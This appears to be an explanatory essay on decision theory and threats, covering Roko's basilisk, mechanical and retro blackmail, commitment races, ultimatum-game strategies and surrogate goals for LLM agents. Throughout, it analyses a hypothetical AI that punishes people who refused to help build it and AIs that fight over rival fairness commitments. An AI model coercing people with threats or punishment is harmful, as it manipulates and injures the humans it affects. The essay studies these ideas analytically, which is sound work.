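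When Less Wrong lifted its ban in 2015, nobody had precisely defined a blackmail-free equilibrium or proved that rational agents would reach one. Research on cooperation had progressed further. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical logic to design programs that read each other's code and cooperate in a single round of the game. The programs need not be identical, and they never cooperate with a program that defects against them. There still seems to be no comparable general result about threats.

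The difficulty shows up when each side chooses a policy:

| | She ignores threats | She gives in to threats |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI punishes refusal** | AI −60, target −50 | AI 120, target −10 |
| **The AI spares refusers** | AI 0, target 0 | AI 0, target 0 |

This game has the same two Nash equilibria as the game with one target. In the first, a target ignores threats and the AI spares her. In the second, she gives in because the AI would punish her for refusing. She prefers the first, while the AI prefers the second. A proof would have to explain why rational agents end up in the first.

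### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares test the policy on a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish information incriminating both her and her victim, which would cause each of them $1,000,000 of damage. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. It stops only if the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours. She predicts his behavior perfectly, and starts the program only if she foresees that he will pay. He then receives a letter telling him that it is running.

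Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend that the victim pay, since he can now only choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can work this out, and so can safely blackmail people who follow these theories. Those people would gladly have paid beforehand for a way to commit themselves to refusing.

A victim who follows functional decision theory considers what would happen if his decision procedure produced each answer. If it produced "pay", the blackmailer would have foreseen this and started the program, and he would lose $1,000. If it produced "refuse", she would have left him alone and he would never have received the letter, so he refuses.

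The policy can be right even if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. If she wrongly takes a refuser for a payer 0.09 per cent of the time, refusing loses an average of $900, while paying always loses $1,000. The victim should then refuse even with the letter in his hand, although he knows that she has misjudged him and that he is about to lose a million dollars. The break-even rate is 0.1 per cent. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011 per cent as a rate at which he would pay, but this must be a slip for 0.11 per cent, since at 0.011 per cent refusing loses only $110.)

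Functional decision theory therefore does not recommend refusing every threat. The larger the punishment, the more certain a target must be that the threatener will not misjudge her.

### Why committing late may not help

A victim who foresaw mechanical blackmail could bind himself to refuse. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* uses the retro blackmail problem to show that an AI following causal decision theory may not do this even when it can. In this problem, the researcher with stolen source code has a virus that will cost the AI $150 million unless the AI pays him $100 million. Before he decides whether to release the virus, the AI can rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay.

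The researcher forecasts the AI's behavior by working out what its original program would do, including whether it would rewrite itself to refuse. Nothing the AI does now can cause a change in that original program, so an AI that follows causal decision theory treats the forecast as fixed. If the researcher expects it to rewrite itself, he will not release the virus, so rewriting gains it nothing. If he expects it not to, he will release the virus, and an AI that had bound itself to refuse would lose $150 million instead of $100 million. The AI therefore does not rewrite itself, and the researcher, foreseeing this, releases the virus.

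If the AI were certain that the virus was coming, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the change, because $49 million plus the ransom is less than $150 million. Considering the change earlier would not help, because the program that the researcher will study already exists when the AI first runs, so the same reasoning applies from that moment.

To solve this problem, an AI has to choose the best policy and also recognise that the researcher's model of it is running the same reasoning and will reach the same conclusion. If it counted only the physical effects of its choice, it would still pay the researcher. If it decides to rewrite itself so that it will refuse to pay, the model reaches the same decision, and the researcher does not release the virus.

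People have a similar problem with anyone who judges them on old evidence. Suppose a future AI uses a woman's letters from 2010 to estimate how she would have reacted to a threat. A vow she makes in 2030 to ignore all threats will protect her only if the letters already suggested that she would make it.

### Races to commit first

Just as a target has reason to be someone who ignores threats, an AI has reason to be one that punishes refusal whether or not this works. If the target learns that the AI is like this, she does better to contribute. But if she ignores threats regardless, she refuses and the AI punishes her, which is the worst outcome in the table for both.

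Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that agents who consider only the consequences of their options, and not how the situation arose, have a reason to commit themselves as early as possible. He called such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards, because they usually give in to credible threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel wins, unless the other driver does so at the same moment. Each driver therefore has a reason to act before he has thought carefully.

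Kokotajlo explains that who commits first in such a race depends on whether an agent learns of the other's commitment before settling its own, not on clock time. The basilisk's target lives decades before the AI, but if she works out its policy and then decides what to do, the AI has in effect committed first. Yudkowsky's advice not to think about blackmailers in detail therefore has a strategic use as well as sparing people nightmares, because someone who decides to ignore threats without studying the AI's policy has committed before the AI.

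*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023), a formal study of irrevocable commitments, reaches a similar conclusion about order. It describes a "threat to the threat", in which one player commits to a response that deters another from making a threat. This can work if the deterring player commits first, but not if he commits last, because his commitment is then effectively the last move in the game.

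Even commitments that agents make only to protect themselves can lead them to punish each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome where the product of the two sides' gains is largest. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

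For example, suppose each AI could gain at most 10, and the possible compromises run in a straight line from (0, 10) to (10, 5), with the first AI's gain written first. The Nash solution is (10, 5), while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each AI about 6.7. If the first AI commits to the Nash solution and the second to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each thinks the other is demanding too much. They could meet years later and go to war over the difference.

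### Accepting an unfair demand some of the time

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents that "act like idiots" when they meet someone who seems committed. He gave the example of an ultimatum game in which two players divide $10. If he thinks $5 each is fair but the other player demands $6, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. Her expected winnings would then be just under $5 (5/6 × $6), which is less than she would get by asking for a fair share. Committing to the demand earlier would not change this.

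The same rule works for any demand of more than $5. If she demands *d* dollars, he agrees with a probability just below 5/*d*, which is a little over half for a demand of $9. Always refusing such demands would also deter her, but he would get nothing whenever she made one. Under this rule, he gets an average of about $3.33 when she demands $6. LessWrong's entry *ultimatum game* reports similar behavior in experiments, where people reject offers below $5 more often as the offers get lower.

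The rule also allows for honest disagreement about what is fair. Two AIs that disagreed would sometimes fail to reach a deal, but neither would try to hurt the other, and both would usually get something. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises an earlier version of Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

A similar calculation shows how often someone could give in to a threat without making it profitable. The basilisk's target could give in just under a third of the time, and the victim of mechanical blackmail could pay 99.9 per cent of the time. On average, the blackmailer would then receive $999 but suffer $1,000 of damage, so she would still do better to leave him alone. If she blackmailed him by mistake, he would lose about $2,000 on average, instead of the million he would lose by always refusing.

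Nobody has turned this into a general theory. Wei Dai replied that he had been thinking about commitment races on and off since 2009 and did not know how to extend Yudkowsky's reasoning beyond the particular game. Yudkowsky agreed there was a basic problem he could not resolve and said he had only described properties a solution should have.

The rule also assumes that the threatener acts in its own interest and can foresee how people will respond. If it has already committed itself to punishing refusal no matter what it loses by doing so, making its threat unprofitable will not stop it. A target who never gives in may therefore still be hurt, even though nobody gains by threatening her.

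### Telling a threat from an offer

An agent can ignore threats and accept trades only if it can tell them apart. Miller and colleagues, who suggest that an AI might change its goal to resist blackmail, point out that blackmail is hard to define. Someone who insists on at least $80 when dividing $100 seems close to a blackmailer, unlike someone who asks for $50 or a barista who withholds a latte until the customer pays $3.95. But all three are saying that the other person will lose something by not agreeing. The AI might also want to keep bribing some of its enemies to become allies.

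The usual way to distinguish a threat from an offer is to compare what someone proposes to do with a baseline, meaning what would have happened otherwise. One possible baseline is what they would do if they knew you would never respond. The barista would still keep the coffee, so she is making an offer. The blackmailer would not run her program, since it would incriminate her and gain her nothing, so she is making a threat.

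By this test, an AI that would spare people if it knew it could not influence them is also making a threat. An AI that hated non-contributors would punish them anyway, so ignoring it would not prevent the punishment, though contributing might.

The test can give awkward results. The lender whose legal fees exceeded the debt would not sue a borrower who was never going to respond, so under the test his contract with the third party makes his demand a threat. But he is asking only for his own money, and soon nobody would lend to a borrower who ignored such demands on principle. Most people would instead use a baseline that includes the borrower's duty to repay. People who disagree about what they owe one another will therefore disagree about which demands are threats.

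Rewards raise the same problem. Suppose the AI promised contributors a wonderful life and everyone else an ordinary one. This is an offer if the AI would otherwise have given everybody an ordinary life, but a threat to take something away from non-contributors if it would have given everybody a wonderful one, as a benevolent AI presumably would if it could.

### Refusals that nobody foresees

Refusing to respond to a threat deters only a threatener who expects the refusal. If the blackmailer in the mechanical case started her program against people chosen at random, a man who refused would lose a million dollars without having prevented anything. Anyone can claim to ignore threats, so a blackmailer needs better evidence than the claim to expect a refusal.

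AI agents might be able to prove their commitments by showing one another their code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) studies games in which each agent first makes a commitment and then acts. Unconditional commitments can improve outcomes in some games by ruling out threats, but in the prisoner's dilemma no unconditional commitment by one agent leads both to cooperate. Conditional commitments such as "I will cooperate if you do" can achieve more. But existing methods for making them require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways.

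*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) presents another approach, which does not depend on refusal. A person gives an AI agent an extra goal so that threats are aimed at something the person does not really care about. For example, an agent that manages that person's money might respond to a threat to destroy some worthless tokens exactly as it would to a threat to destroy the money. A threatener could then target the tokens instead, and if negotiations failed, only the tokens would be lost.

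The researchers tested four ways of making language models respond the same way to both kinds of threat. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked about as well as a three-step procedure that guided the model's response. The researchers also warned that the change must not make the agent behave worse when nobody is threatening the surrogate goal.

Neither method would help a human target of the basilisk much, because she has no source code to show and cannot make herself fear losing a worthless token as much as she fears torture.

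### What refusal does for people facing a future AI

A target of the basilisk loses much less by refusing than a victim who already has a blackmailer's letter. She keeps the 10 units she would otherwise have contributed, and she loses nothing unless somebody builds the AI and it punishes her anyway. She also does not have to decide which decision theory is correct. An AI that follows causal decision theory will spare her because it gains nothing by punishing her, and one that chooses policies has a reason to spare her because she ignores threats.

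Someone who ignores the threat does whatever she would have done without it. If she already gives to AI safety research because she thinks it does good, she can continue. If everyone ignored the threat, the AI's policy of punishment would not change how many people contributed, so the AI would have no reason to punish anyone.

One person's refusal may not protect them if the AI has to apply the same policy to everyone. If 40 of 100 targets gave in, punishing refusers would be worthwhile for the AI, and the other 60 would suffer. Refusers would be safe only if at least two thirds of the targets ignored the threat.

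An AI that could tell how likely each person was to give in would gain by threatening only those who were more than one third likely to do so. Anyone who reliably ignored threats would therefore be safe, whatever other people did. Someone who had been quite likely to give in but refused in the end would be in more danger. Even then, the AI would have a reason to punish her only if her choice had depended on its real policy. Someone who cannot find out what that policy will be is not basing her choice on it, even if the idea of punishment frightens her.
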